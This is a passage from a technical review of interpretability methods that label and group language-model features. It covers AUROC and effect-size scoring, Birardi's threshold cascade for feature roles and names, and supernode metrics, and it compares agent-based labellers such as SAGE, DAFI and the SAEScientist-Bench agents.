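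A score can also account for how often a feature fires. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) searched for features in models that control robots, and multiplied d by the fraction of samples in which the feature was among the most active. With invented numbers, a feature with d = 2 that is among the most active in 2% of samples scores 0.04, and one with d = 0.5 that is among the most active in 60% scores 0.30. This favours broad features over narrow ones, so a feature for a single city would score lower than a vague feature for places, even if the experimenter was looking for the city.

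When a concept is rare, a feature can have a high AUROC even though most of the texts that activate it lack the concept. Suppose a feature fires on 95% of the texts that contain a concept and 2% of those that don't. If it fires equally strongly each time, its AUROC is 0.965. But if only 100 texts in 7,700 contain the concept, the feature fires on 95 of them and on 152 others, so more than 60% of the texts that activate it lack the concept. AUROC does not depend on how common the concept is, which makes it useful for comparing features, but it doesn't measure how often the label would be right in ordinary text.

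### Choosing the best concept for each feature

These scores can also be used to label a whole dictionary. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, did this with sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". They combined 77 occupations and five verbs in every possible way, which gave 29,645 sentences and 159 concepts, such as "actor as subject" and "chef as object". They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' representations of these sentences and then labelled the features in three steps:

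1. Calculate the AUROC of each feature for each of the 159 concepts on the training sentences, which made up 80% of the total.
2. Give the feature the concept with the highest score.
3. Calculate the AUROC for that concept again on the 10% of sentences held back for testing.

The third step is necessary because every feature has a highest-scoring concept, even a feature whose activations are random. Suppose an experimenter scores such a feature on 159 concepts, using ten concept texts and ten controls for each concept. If the scores are roughly independent, the highest will be about 0.85 by chance. On new texts, the score for the same concept would fall to around 0.5.

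Searching for the best feature for one concept carries the same risk, and dictionaries are much larger than lists of concepts. If a feature's activations are random and all different, the chance that five concept texts all score higher than five controls is 1 in 252. In a dictionary of 10,000 such features, about 40 would separate the texts perfectly. In one with 2.5 million, the size Birardi uses, nearly 10,000 would. Real features often don't activate, which produces ties, so the true numbers would be lower, but a perfect score on ten texts is still weak evidence if it comes from a large search. Testing on a second set of ten texts would probably eliminate all 40 chance matches in the smaller dictionary.

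Zhang and McCoy had far more data than this. Each occupation is the subject of about 300 training sentences, so a random feature's best score would be only about 0.54. Their average test scores ranged from 72.5% for ModernBERT, a model that produces sentence representations, to 97.9% for the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The language models' scores may look slightly too good in comparison, because for these models Zhang and McCoy chose the training settings that gave the best feature scores on validation sentences. For the sentence-representation models, they chose settings by weighing sparsity against reconstruction.

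Very different dictionaries can also have the same average AUROC across features. A feature that never fires has an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair is a tie. An average of 0.725 could therefore mean that every feature is mediocre, or that 45% are perfect and 55% never fire. Anyone using the labels also needs the distribution of scores.

Testing on new sentences guards against labels that fit by chance, but it does not reveal a confound shared by the training and test sentences. For example, a feature might respond to "actor" whether the actor is the subject or the object. For the concept "actor as subject", it fires on every concept sentence and on the 1 in 77 control sentences where the actor is the object. Its AUROC is about 0.99, and it would score just as well on the test sentences, which come from the same template, yet the label would be wrong about the actor's role. With hard negatives,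 where every control sentence has the actor as its object, the AUROC would fall to 0.5, exposing the error.

Researchers can also use statistics to correct for the size of the search. At each layer, Zhou and colleagues kept the 50 features with the largest d for each side of a contrast, provided that they passed a Mann–Whitney test. This test counts wins and ties as AUROC does, and calculates how likely such a result would be by chance. They set the threshold at p < 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction, which divides it by the number of tests. With 12,000 features, each would need a p-value below about one in 1.2 million. This removes most features that scored well by chance, but it does not correct the scores of those that remain. The largest values of d in a search are probably overestimates, and the simplest way to find out by how much is to measure them again on new texts.

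To find features that detect toxic language, the Qwen Team chose features using 4,000 texts in each of 13 languages and tested them on 1,000 others, flagging a text as toxic if any of the chosen features fired. In English, this reached an F1 score above 0.90, where F1 combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were toxic. This score may be slightly inflated because it comes from the layer that did best on the test texts. Using more than a few features helped little. The team also applied the English features to the other languages, where many still worked, especially in the larger of the two models. This is a harder test than using new texts from the same collection, because features that only detected English words would have failed it.

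### Position, strength and rare meanings

Most contrast scores don't record where in a text a feature responds. On "The capital of Texas is Austin", a feature that detects "Austin" and a feature that promotes it can have the same maximum activation, the first on "Austin" and the second on "is". If the experimenter keeps only the maximum, both features get the same score. The peak token in a CPAS distinguishes them, so it is worth recording even when control texts are available.

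Averaging across tokens can lose information the model needs, as well as the location of a peak. Grant and colleagues trained some autoencoders on activations averaged over the 50 tokens that encode a robot's next movements. For one robot model, π0.5, the average no longer distinguished between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. When they put the reconstructed activations back into the model, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the autoencoder reproduced the averages with little error. Averaging did not have this effect on another model, SmolVLA, so the loss depends on how a model uses the individual tokens.

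A contrast score can keep some information about position if it uses activations on the same kind of token in every text. Zhang and McCoy took the language models' activations only at the full stop, after the models had read the whole sentence. For the Dallas graph, an experimenter could compare activations on "is" in questions about the capital of Texas with activations on "is" in questions about other capitals. This would test a feature that promotes "Austin" on the token where it should respond, but would miss its responses on other tokens.

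The fields that count peaks do not record how strong the responses are. For feature 74108, the activations of 26.3 and 62.9 each count as one functional peak. Its response of 29.9 in the fourth probe does not count, although it is stronger than the peak of 26.3 in the second. With a threshold of zero, firing rates also count a barely detectable response as much as the strongest one. A higher threshold helps, but the right level varies from feature to feature. AUROC uses only the order of the responses, so a control text with a response just below those of the concept texts affects it the same way as one far below.

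All of these summaries can miss a rare second meaning. Suppose a feature fires on every text about Texas and also on 1 in 200 control texts, all of them about a software framework. Its AUROC is still at least 0.995. The summaries can also undervalue a feature with a narrow meaning. If a feature fires only on texts about Texan oil, and these make up 2% of the Texas texts, its AUROC is 0.51 and its d is about 0.2, although "Texan oil" would be an excellent label. An experimenter who sorted features by either score would probably miss it. The software texts and the oil texts are easy to spot in the full table of activations, which for a few probes and a thousand features is small enough to publish alongside the signatures.

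## Turning the numbers into a role and a name by fixed rules

Once every feature has a signature, Birardi's pipeline gives it a role and a name. The role describes the kind of job the feature seems to do, and the name identifies the word or concept involved. In the label "Say (Austin)", for example, "Say" is the role and "Austin" is the name. The pipeline assigns the role using fixed thresholds, so anyone who has the signature can see which condition a feature met or failed. Birardi prefers rules to a clustering algorithm because clustering can group two features without a reason that a person could check.

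### The decision cascade

The rules form a cascade. The pipeline tries them in order, and the first one that fits decides the role.

| Order | Role | Condition | Form of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single-token detector | Peak consistency of at least 0.80, and no more than one distinct peak | Texas |
| 2 | Say-X | Functional-versus-semantic difference of at least 50, functional confidence of at least 0.90, and layer 7 or later | Say (Austin) |
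| 3 | Relationship | Median sparsity below 0.45 | (Texas) related |
| 4 | Concept detector | Layer 3 or earlier, or semantic confidence of at least 0.50, or a functional-versus-semantic difference below 50 | Texas |
| 5 | Review | None of the above | Left to a person |

Birardi calls the single-token detector "Semantic (Dictionary)" and the concept detector "Semantic (Concept)".

A single-token detector must have only one distinct peak and meet the 0.80 threshold for peak consistency. If a feature has only one distinct peak, all its active probes peak on the same word. If peak consistency also leaves out silent probes, it is then always 1, and the threshold has no effect. If silent probes count, the threshold excludes narrow features, such as one that responds only to "Dallas" when a single probe mentions the city.

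For Say-X, a difference of at least 50 means that the feature's strongest response to a functional word is at least twice its strongest response to a content word:

(max_func − max_sem) / max_func ≥ 0.5, so max_func ≥ 2 × max_sem

A relationship feature must have a sparsity below 0.45, which means that its mean activation is more than 55% of its peak. Since no token can exceed the peak, the feature must be active on more than 55% of the tokens, or at least six in a ten-token probe. A feature that responded only to the words "state containing" in such a probe would have a sparsity of at least 0.8 and would fail, although those words express a relation. The rule selects features that are active across most of a sentence, whether or not they have anything to do with a relation.

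Birardi set the thresholds by hand, after printing out activations and annotating them over several days. The November 2025 version of the paper describes this as refinement on held-out examples, but according to its appendix, all the tuning used circuits that were also part of the evaluation. The thresholds may therefore suit those circuits better than new ones. In a later check, however, moving any of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features.

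### Running published features through the rules

A feature's label can depend heavily on details outside the table. Feature 74108 in layer 20, for example, has the published label "Say (capital)". If only the fourth probe counts as active, the feature has a single peak, presumably on "the", and the pipeline would label it a detector of that word.

If the second probe is also included, the feature has two distinct peaks and moves on to the Say-X rule. It easily meets the conditions on the functional-versus-semantic difference and the layer, but its functional confidence reaches 0.90 only if "is" and "the" count as the same type of token. The pipeline can therefore produce the published role only if it includes the weaker probe and pools the functional words.

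The two peaks also lead to different names. In the second probe, the peak is at "is" and the next content word is "Austin". In the fourth, the next content word after the peak is "capital". The pipeline produces the published name if it uses the stronger peak. That choice is reasonable, but the name then doesn't account for the other response. The second probe is already about the capital of Texas when the feature responds, so "capital" would be an odd continuation there.

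The published feature named "iPhone" should be classed as a single-token detector, but it meets that rule only if the pipeline treats probes with weak peaks as inactive. The rule allows one distinct peak, and the feature's response table also shows weak peaks on "Apple", any one of which would add a second. If the pipeline counts those probes as active, the feature is classed as a concept detector instead, assuming it responds mainly to content words and only to a few of them.

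The name would still be "iPhone", because that is the content word with the strongest response. But a detector of the word "iPhone" should not respond to a sentence about the MacBook, while a feature for Apple's products might. Readers can't tell these two roles apart from the name alone, because both kinds of detector are named with a bare word. Similarly, the name of another published feature, "Hopper", could stand for one surname or for a wider set of related words.

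Feature 72774 in layer 1 has the label "(capital) related". Across the Dallas probes it peaks on "city", "state" and "primary", which is too many distinct peaks for a single-token detector, and layer 1 is too early for Say-X. Its activation is spread widely enough to put its median sparsity below 0.45, which makes it a relationship feature. If the sparsity had been slightly above that threshold, the feature would have become a concept detector, because the concept rule accepts everything up to layer 3, and it would have been named after a single peak, probably "city", "state" or "primary".

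Feature 11998 in layer 22 is harder to place. Its highest activation is 21.47 on "Dallas" and 20.13 on "is", and it doesn't respond to any other word the pipeline considers for names. The functional-versus-semantic difference is

100 × (20.13 − 21.47) / 21.47 ≈ −6

so the feature is far from qualifying as Say-X, and the pipeline names it "Dallas". But the probe about Dallas ends with "is Dallas". If the response to "is" comes from that sentence, the feature is almost as active just before the word as on it, and it may both promote "Dallas" and respond to it. The cascade allows only one role per feature, so the label doesn't record the second possibility.

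### What the order of the rules decides

The pipeline applies the single-token rule before the Say-X rule and, as written, to any token. It can therefore mislabel features meant for the Say-X rule. All five Dallas probes contain "is", so a feature that promotes the answer in each of them may peak on "is" every time. It would then have one distinct peak and perfect consistency, and the pipeline would name it "is". Feature 74108 avoids this only because it also peaks on another word. Restricting the single-token rule to content words or checking for Say-X first would solve the problem.

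The November 2025 version dealt with such conflicts differently. When a feature met the conditions for more than one role, it received a score for each:

score = 0.4 × peak consistency + 0.3 × confidence for that role + 0.2 × layer prior + 0.1 × sparsity consistency

The *layer prior* expresses how typical the feature's layer is for the role. Suppose a feature in layer 20 always peaks on "is", and give it a consistency and confidence of 1 and a sparsity consistency of 0.8 for both roles. With an invented layer prior of 0.2 for a single-token detector and 0.9 for Say-X, the scores are

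- single-token detector: 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.82
- Say-X: 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.96.

The weighted score would label this feature Say-X, whereas the cascade labels it a detector of "is". The cascade is much easier to follow, since the 2025 paper gives the weights but no formula for the layer prior. But when two rules conflict, the cascade always applies the earlier one, however well the later one fits.

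The concept rule comes later and works more as a default than as a test. A feature has to meet only one of its three conditions. One of them, a functional-versus-semantic difference below 50, requires only that the strongest response to a content word be more than half the strongest response to a functional word. A feature that peaked on a different, unrelated content word in every probe would qualify, and the pipeline would name it after whichever word produced the highest activation. Feature 44686 in layer 20 is a milder case, which peaks on "Dallas", "is" and "Texas" in different probes and has the published name "Texas".

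Very few kinds of feature can therefore reach the review bin. Such a feature must

- be in layer 4 or later
- respond to functional words at least twice as strongly as to content words
- have a semantic confidence below 0.50 and a median sparsity of at least 0.45
- fail the single-token rule
- be too early for Say-X (layers 4 to 6) or have a functional confidence below 0.90.

If the pipeline pools the functional words, every feature with a functional peak has a functional confidence of 1 and can go into the review bin only if it is in layer 4, 5 or 6. An ambiguous feature in any other layer gets a definite role, so a small review bin is not evidence that the other labels are sound.

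The layer conditions also build in assumptions about how the model works. Birardi describes Say-X features as belonging to the later half of the model, but in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, that half starts at layer 13. Layer 7 is only about a quarter of the way through. This affected labels in an early run on 39 features of the Dallas graph, where three of the 11 features named "Say (Austin)" came from layers 7 to 12.

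Those three labels may still be right, because a CLT feature at layer 7 also contributes to all later layers and so can affect the output directly. But the same is true at layer 5, where the rule doesn't allow a Say-X label. A fixed layer number also corresponds to a different relative depth in models with different numbers of layers. Layer 7 is past the middle of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, but only a sixth of the way through Gemma-2-9B, which has 42.

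The concept rule assumes that features in layers 0 to 3 respond to words in the prompt and don't promote an output. This is plausible for feature 40780 in layer 0, which peaks on "is" and is named after that word, because the model has done little computation toward an answer by that layer. The assumption is weaker for layer 3, and the pipeline can't detect when it is wrong because it never tests for Say-X there.

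### From a role to a name

A single-token or concept detector is named after the content word on which it peaks most strongly. If it has no peak on a content word, as with the layer 0 features for "is", the pipeline uses the word on which the feature was active in the seed prompt.

Say-X features need an extra step because they peak on words such as "is" and "the", which would make poor names. The pipeline recognises these words from a list of about 87 English functional tokens, covering forms of "to be", articles, prepositions, conjunctions, relative pronouns and auxiliary verbs. When a feature peaks on one of them, the pipeline looks for the nearest content word up to seven tokens away, in a direction that depends on the functional word.

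| Peak | Direction of the search | Example | Resulting target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is", "has", "the", "in" and most others | Forward | The capital is Austin | Austin |
| "of" | Backward in the specification, forward in the code | capital of Texas | "capital" or "Texas" |
| "and", "or", "but", commas, colons | Both, with forward preferred in a tie | Texas, Oklahoma | Oklahoma |

For Say-X features, searching forward from "of" seems better than searching backward, though Birardi treats the forward search as a known error in the code. A Say-X label is a claim about the next word, and in "the capital of Texas" the word after "of" is "Texas". The model has already read "capital", so a feature active on "of" is unlikely to be promoting it. Searching backward would be better for finding which noun the phrase is about. The same objection to searching backward applies to commas and conjunctions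 whenever the nearest content word comes before them.

A forward search can also pick a word beyond the next one. In "The largest state is in the north", a feature that peaks on "is" would get the label "Say (north)", although the next word is "in" and "north" is three tokens away. A shorter window would keep the name closer to what the model is about to output, but it would leave more features without a target. If the window has no content word, the pipeline marks the feature "functional-only" and normally excludes it from Say-X.

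Relationship features are active on most words, so a single peak says little about them. The pipeline instead combines a feature's activations on each content word across all the probes and picks the word with the highest total. The candidates are the words of the seed prompt and the names already given to the concept features. The winner is often only slightly ahead:

| Feature (all in layer 1) | Label | Highest combined activations | Lead over the runner-up |
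|---|---|---|---|
| 12928 | (Texas) related | Texas 100.97, Dallas 91.24, state 90.70 | 11% |
| 52044 | (containing) related | containing 125.94, capital 118.34, state 110.75 | 6% |
| 72774 | (capital) related | capital 101.81, containing 97.75, seat 92.93 | 4% |

All three features respond strongly to nearly everything in a sentence about states and capitals. The numbers would fit three broad features for geography or government about as well as the three separate relations their names suggest. Publishing the top three words with each label would let readers see this.

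Some words make useless names, so users can put them on a *blacklist*, and the pipeline will skip them and use the next-best word. Typical entries are "entity" and "attribute", which appeared at the start of the early Dallas probes to show what kind of concept each probe was about. Feature 12928 peaked on these words. The blacklist changes only the name, and peaks on blacklisted words still count when the pipeline assigns a role.

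Names longer than one token also cause errors. The pipeline uses only the first token, so it labels a feature promoting "New York" as "Say (New)". An early analysis of a prompt about Oakland, California, produced groups named "United" and "(United) related", presumably from "United States". In a set covering all 50 states, features for New York, New Jersey, New Mexico and New Hampshire could all be named "New". Birardi suggests matching the longest known name instead, which would require a list of entities. For now, he leaves these cases to be corrected by hand.

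The pipeline found no valid groups for the French prompt "le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is"), which Birardi ran with English probes and the English list of functional words. The failure came partly from the language mismatch and partly from the rules, which depend on English word lists. Since "est" isn't on the English list, it counts as a content word. A feature that responds only to "est", just before the answer, would then have a functional-versus-semantic difference of −100, so the rules would exclude it from Say-X and name it "est".

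The results improved after Birardi added French probes and blacklisted more words, including "de", but the groups still needed manual work. Blacklisting "de" stops it from becoming a name but doesn't make it a functional word, so the role can still be wrong. The proper correction is a functional list for each language, with a search direction for each word. Code and mathematics would also need their own lists, perhaps with "return" or "=" serving the function of "is" in English.

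### From names to supernodes

Before grouping the features, the pipeline applies a stability filter, which leaves a feature ungrouped unless it meets the conditions for its role on at least 60% of the probes, or three out of five. According to the November 2025 version, this typically removes 5–10% of the candidates. The rule can't mean that a feature must be active on three probes, because a Dallas feature should respond to only one of the five, and the published groups include one named "Dallas". The 60% makes sense only as a share of the probes that involve the concept, but then the filter tests almost nothing when a concept appears in a single probe.

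The pipeline then merges all features that have the same role and the same name into one supernode. The early run on 39 features of the Dallas graph produced 13 supernodes:

| Supernode | Features | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Say (Austin) | 11 | 7–22 |
| is | 7 | 0 |
| Texas | 5 | 0–20 |
| Say (capital) | 4 | 12–20 |
| Dallas | 3 | 1–22 |
| (Texas) related | 2 | 1 |
| (capital) related | 1 | 1 |
| (containing) related | 1 | 1 |
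| capital | 1 | 0 |
| of | 1 | 0 |
| Three others | 3 in total | |

Much of this matches what a person would expect, with separate groups for the city, the state and the answer. But merging by name can combine features that do different things. The "Texas" group contains features from layer 0, where the model has barely begun to process the word, and from layer 20, near the output. A reader of the graph might want to keep these separate. Conversely, the rules keep "seat" and "capital" apart even where they refer to the same idea, because the words differ.

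The current version works with a much larger Dallas graph. Of its 1,182 selected features, the pipeline puts 458 into eight supernodes, an average of 57 each. The other 724, or 61%, are left out, so the simplified graph shows only part of the computation. The stability filter wouldn't remove that many features at its usual rate, so most of them must drop out for other reasons.

### Completeness and replacement

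Birardi uses two measures from Neuronpedia to compare this grouping with a human annotation of the same prompt. Both measures treat any feature outside the supernodes as an error, just as they treat activity that the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

*Completeness* measures how much of the input to the nodes comes from grouped features or from the tokens of the prompt. It is an average over nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output:

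completeness = Σ (influence of node × explained share of its input) / Σ influence

For example, if two nodes have influences of 0.6 and 0.4, and grouped features and tokens supply 90% of the first node's input and 50% of the second's, completeness is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

*Replacement* is stricter. It measures the share of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes through grouped features at every step. If a path has three steps and each loses 20% to ungrouped features or errors, only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51 of the influence gets through. Because these losses compound, replacement is usually well below completeness.

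| Dallas prompt | Pipeline | Human annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 458 | 21 |
| Supernodes | 8 | 5 |
| Completeness | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Replacement | 0.53 | 0.30 |

An appendix gives 22 features for the human annotation, which makes no practical difference. The pipeline does better on both measures, but it also uses about 22 times as many features. Adding a feature to the groups cannot lower replacement, because influence that counted as error may now count as explained. Per feature, the human selection covers about 12 times as much influence. The annotators were presumably choosing a few features to make the graph readable, which meant accepting lower coverage.

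The scores also depend on the graph. The early Dallas run reached a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.57 with 39 features, on a graph of 322 nodes before selection. The current grouping has almost 12 times as many features and scores no better. Across 82 graphs from four subject areas, the pipeline averages 0.89 for completeness and 0.69 for replacement, so Dallas is one of its weaker results on these measures even though it is the standard example.

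Both measures are calculated from only the graph and a list of which features are in a group, so the names don't affect them. Swapping the labels "Texas" and "Say (Austin)" would leave completeness at 0.83 and replacement at 0.53. The scores also hardly depend on how the features are grouped. For the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, Birardi grouped the same nodes in three ways: by the pipeline's rules, by similarity of activations, and by layer and influence. Completeness was 0.81 and replacement 0.49 each time. Birardi therefore uses the two scores to check coverage and compares the groupings by other means.

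One of those other measures is the share of features in a group that peak on the group's most common token. It was 0.425 for the pipeline, 0.301 for grouping by layer and influence, and 0.183 for grouping by similarity. The similarity of activation patterns within a group was 0.762, 0.415 and 0.130, in the same order. These results do concern the grouping, but the comparison favours the pipeline. Its rules sort features largely by their peak tokens, so its groups should agree on peak tokens more often than other groups. The pipeline also used the responses to all the probes, while the similarity method used only activations on the seed prompt. Comparing the pipeline with clusters based on probe responses would be fairer and would show whether the rules add anything beyond the data they use.

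## Labelling by language models

Birardi's rules can only name a feature after a word in the seed prompt or the probes, and the pipeline writes all its probes before measuring anything. A language model can phrase a label freely and treat "seat" and "capital" as the same idea. If it can also run the model under study, it can write new probes after seeing how a feature responds.

Researchers have used these abilities in two ways. Some have built *agents*, language models that work through a task in several steps, using tools and choosing each step based on earlier results. These agents run experiments on one feature at a time. Others sort all the features of an attribution graph into groups, using evidence from a corpus or from the graph itself instead of writing probes.

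### Agents that test and revise their labels

SAGE, an agent that Han, Xu and colleagues presented in 2026, labels a feature by repeatedly guessing and testing. It starts from the corpus passages that activate the feature most and proposes several explanations. It then writes texts that should activate the feature if an explanation is right, runs the model on them and reads the activations. If the results don't fit, it revises the explanation and tests again. For example, an agent that starts with the label "Texas" might write a sentence about Houston, find that the feature doesn't respond, and narrow the label to the word "Texas".

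Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, describe a similar agent called DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation). It describes which texts activate a feature, which words the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. In their running example, a feature responds to "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", so it leads from cats to affectionate language. DAFI works as follows:

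1. The agent collects texts or single tokens that activate the feature and describes what they have in common.
2. A language model writes texts that should activate the feature if the description is right, and similar texts that shouldn't. The agent measures the feature's activation on both.
3. The agent amplifies the feature in texts that activate it, records which next tokens become more or less likely, and describes the ones that the feature promotes.
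4. It describes the connection between the two, and a language model grades this description from 1 to 5.
5. If any score is too low, the agent changes the part that failed and repeats only the steps that depend on it. It stops after at most ten rounds and keeps the best one.

The second step has two scores. *Coverage* is the share of texts expected to activate the feature that do activate it. *Rejection* is the share of nearby texts expected to leave the feature inactive that do so. These nearby texts are the hard negatives that Birardi's pipeline lacks. DAFI combines the two scores in a harmonic mean:

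input score = 2 × coverage × rejection / (coverage + rejection)

The harmonic mean of coverage and rejection is low if either one is low. Suppose a feature responds to every US state but has the label "Texas". All the Texas texts activate it, so coverage is 1, but most texts about Oklahoma activate it too, so rejection might be 0.2. The harmonic mean is then 0.33, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6.

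Liu and colleagues tested DAFI on sparse autoencoder features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives results for 100 features per row.

| Method | Coverage | Rejection | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 84.6% | 72.8% | 78.3% |
| DAFI, starting from corpus passages | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DAFI, starting from single tokens in a template | 84.8% | 92.6% | 88.5% |

With corpus passages, DAFI scores 13 points higher than SAGE. Most of the difference comes from rejection, where DAFI leads by 18 points, compared with 7 for coverage. So SAGE's labels were fairly good at predicting what would activate a feature but worse at predicting what would not.

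However, the comparison gives DAFI an advantage. DAFI repeatedly revises each label to raise these same scores and then reports the scores from the best round, so some of the improvement may be due to chance and disappear on new test texts.

The revisions make a large difference by DAFI's own measures. Across 250 features, only 8% of the first attempts passed all the tests, compared with 80% of the final versions. The agent also saves notes on revisions that worked. After it had collected notes from 120 features, its pass rate on 50 other features rose from 58% to 92%, and it needed fewer rounds. The pass rate doesn't show whether the notes contain general lessons about features or just lessons about satisfying these tests.

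One of DAFI's standard repairs is questionable. When nearby texts activate a feature that they shouldn't, the repair is to add exclusions to the label and write harder negative texts. But if a feature labelled "Texas" also responds to Oklahoma, the label should be broadened, because "Texas but not Oklahoma" is even less accurate than "Texas".

A general-purpose agent can also get a good input score. Liu and colleagues gave the same task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the same language model as DAFI. With no budget limit, it reached 94.0% on 25 features. But it used 13.3 million tokens per feature, about 17 times as many as DAFI, and was worse than DAFI at describing the words that features promote.

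### Trying every token in a template

Collecting corpus passages means running the model over millions of tokens, which is wasteful for someone who wants to label only a few features. DAFI can instead insert single tokens into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and check which tokens activate the feature. In the main test, the template was just the marker that opens every text, giving one two-token text for each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary.

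Labels based on this scan had an input score of 72.7% before revision and 88.5% after. Labels based on corpus passages scored 82.1% and 91.4%. The remaining gap is entirely in coverage, since the final labels from templates were slightly better at rejecting nearby texts.

Short templates can miss features that depend on context. No token activated feature 3450 in layer 18 on its own. The agent then put "Despite" before each token, and 39 of them activated the feature, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". With only a fixed set of two-token texts, the feature would have seemed dead. The agent ran extra scans of this kind for only five of the 100 features.

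The scan can also find tokens that the corpus passages don't show. For feature 1830 in the same layer, the highlighted word in Neuronpedia's 45 passages was mostly the English "the". The scan found 22 other tokens, among them "InThe", "inthe" and the Italian "nel", "nella" and "nei", which all mean "in the". The agent's most specific label, Italian words of this type, had perfect coverage and rejection, but "InThe" (40.25) and "inthe" (29.00) activated the feature more strongly than any Italian token reported (at most 21.75).

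The label therefore got perfect scores even though it left out the strongest responses. This can happen because both sets of test texts come from the label. If neither set includes English phrases, the scores can't show that the feature responds to them.

For a single feature, template probing needs about 595,000 token positions on average, 87% fewer than the 4.7 million in a corpus scan. For all 100 features, template probing needed 8.8 million positions, more than the corpus scan, which serves every feature at once. Each extra template scan served only the feature that prompted it, and most of the positions came from the five features that needed more context. Template probing would therefore be a poor choice for an attribution graph with hundreds of features unless the features shared their scans.

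### When a feature responds to one thing and promotes another

DAFI also scores its description of the words that a feature promotes. When the agent amplifies the feature, each possible next token's *logit* changes. The logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The output score is

output score = (increases the description fits − decreases the description fits) / all increases

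The calculation uses up to 30 of the largest logit increases and 30 of the largest decreases. In an invented example, the logit of "cute" rises by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, while "fierce" falls by 1. The description "affectionate words" fits the first two, which account for 5 of the total increase of 6, so it scores 5/6 ≈ 0.83. "Words describing animals" also fits "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Subtracting the decreases prevents a vague description from scoring well just because it fits everything.

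DAFI averaged 66.7% on this score. Token Change, an earlier method that describes the tokens that become more likely but doesn't revise the description, averaged 27.8% on the same 100 features.

For 215 features, DAFI found reliable descriptions of both the input and the output. Liu and colleagues then compared the two, using a language model whose judgements they reviewed:

| Relation | Share | Example of input | Promoted words |
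|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | mortar, limestone, blocks |
| Different but related concepts | 63.7% | Tourism | Malibu, Kauai, Puglia |
| No clear connection | 7.0% | The word "progress" | whilst, enquiry |

70.7% of these features respond to one thing and promote another. The exact share depends on where one sets the boundaries between the groups. For example, the middle group includes a feature that responds to legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "enacted", but another reader might well put it in the first group. When two of the researchers independently classified 40 features, they agreed on only 70% of them.

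A label based only on what activates a feature often doesn't describe the feature's output. Under Birardi's rules, a feature that responds to "tourism" and promotes "Malibu" would be named "tourism", because it peaks on a content word. That name would be correct, but it wouldn't help explain why the model then wrote "Malibu".

### Agents that search for a feature

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the reverse task of finding a feature for a given concept. Its 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, such as Portuguese, cats, job postings and clinical symptoms, with three concepts tested at two layers. In each task, the agent must choose one feature from a dictionary of 131,072 for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a larger model trained to follow instructions. The agent can submit up to 64 texts at a time and either ask for the most active features or measure features it has already found.

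The benchmark scores the chosen feature on eight texts that express the concept and twelve that don't, eight of which are hard negatives, such as English texts about Portuguese. The selectivity score rescales AUROC so that 0 means chance and 100 means perfect separation. For the steering score, the benchmark amplifies the feature while the model answers ordinary requests, and another language model rates how strongly the concept appears in the answers. The score is the improvement over the rating for normal answers or for answers steered in a random direction, whichever rating is higher.

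Tan and colleagues compared ten agents with features that experts had chosen:

| Measure | Best agent | Expert features |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 98.92 |
| Steering | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 57.75 |
| Prominence among all active features | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) | 100 by definition |

The agents were almost as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts, but their features had much less effect on the model's output. A feature can detect a concept very well and still do little to promote it, as the results from DAFI also suggest.

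The gap in selectivity may be smaller than it looks, because the experts checked their features on the same texts that the benchmark uses for scoring. The expert feature for Portuguese separates those texts perfectly. But it activated more strongly on an English description of the Portuguese language written by the agent GPT-5.6 Sol (33.67) than on either of Sol's two Portuguese texts (20.96 and 26.81). Sol chose a feature that stayed at zero on the English description and steered the model slightly better than the expert feature. Sol's feature still scored only 64 overall, against 95 for the expert feature, because its activations were weak and its prominence score was low.

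Agents also made mistakes in reading their own results:

- Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate for Portuguese on a sentence in three languages. The feature activated at 3.81 on the Portuguese version and 4.50 on the English one, but the agent submitted it anyway. It had no steering effect.
- GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that activated at 70.25 on a patient history containing no symptoms. The agent's report dismissed this response as negligible. The feature probably tracked the format of medical records, and amplifying it turned a request for a self-introduction into a rambling patient history.
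- GPT-5.6 Luna submitted a feature for Portuguese that responded strongly (33.83) to a passage about Sunday mornings. On a restaurant booking in Portuguese, it didn't respond at all.

In the first two cases, the agent had written a suitable test and the result counted clearly against the label, so better probes alone would not have prevented the error. A simple fixed rule would have, such as one that rejects any feature that responds more strongly to a control than to the target.

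The agents sometimes used their tests well. While looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one that activated at 32.92 on a sentence about a cat on a windowsill. The model then tried "Copycat killer" (44.00) and "Catalytic converter" (24.54), concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat", and rejected it. The feature it chose instead scored 30.96, 1.27 and 0 on the same three texts.

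More searching did not reliably lead to better choices. Sol wrote an average of 115 different texts per task, about three times as many as Kimi K3, but Kimi K3 had the best overall score and Sol came seventh.

### Grouping features by their corpus descriptions

An attribution graph needs labels for hundreds of features, which makes a separate investigation of each one expensive. Patel and colleagues instead give a language model, GPT-5 mini, short descriptions based on each feature's top corpus passages. It also sees the seed prompt and the three likeliest next tokens. It then forms supernodes in three phases:

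1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 features with the highest influence, groups them and names the groups.
2. It reads the remaining descriptions in batches of 50. It adds each feature to an existing group or leaves it out, and only rarely creates a new group.
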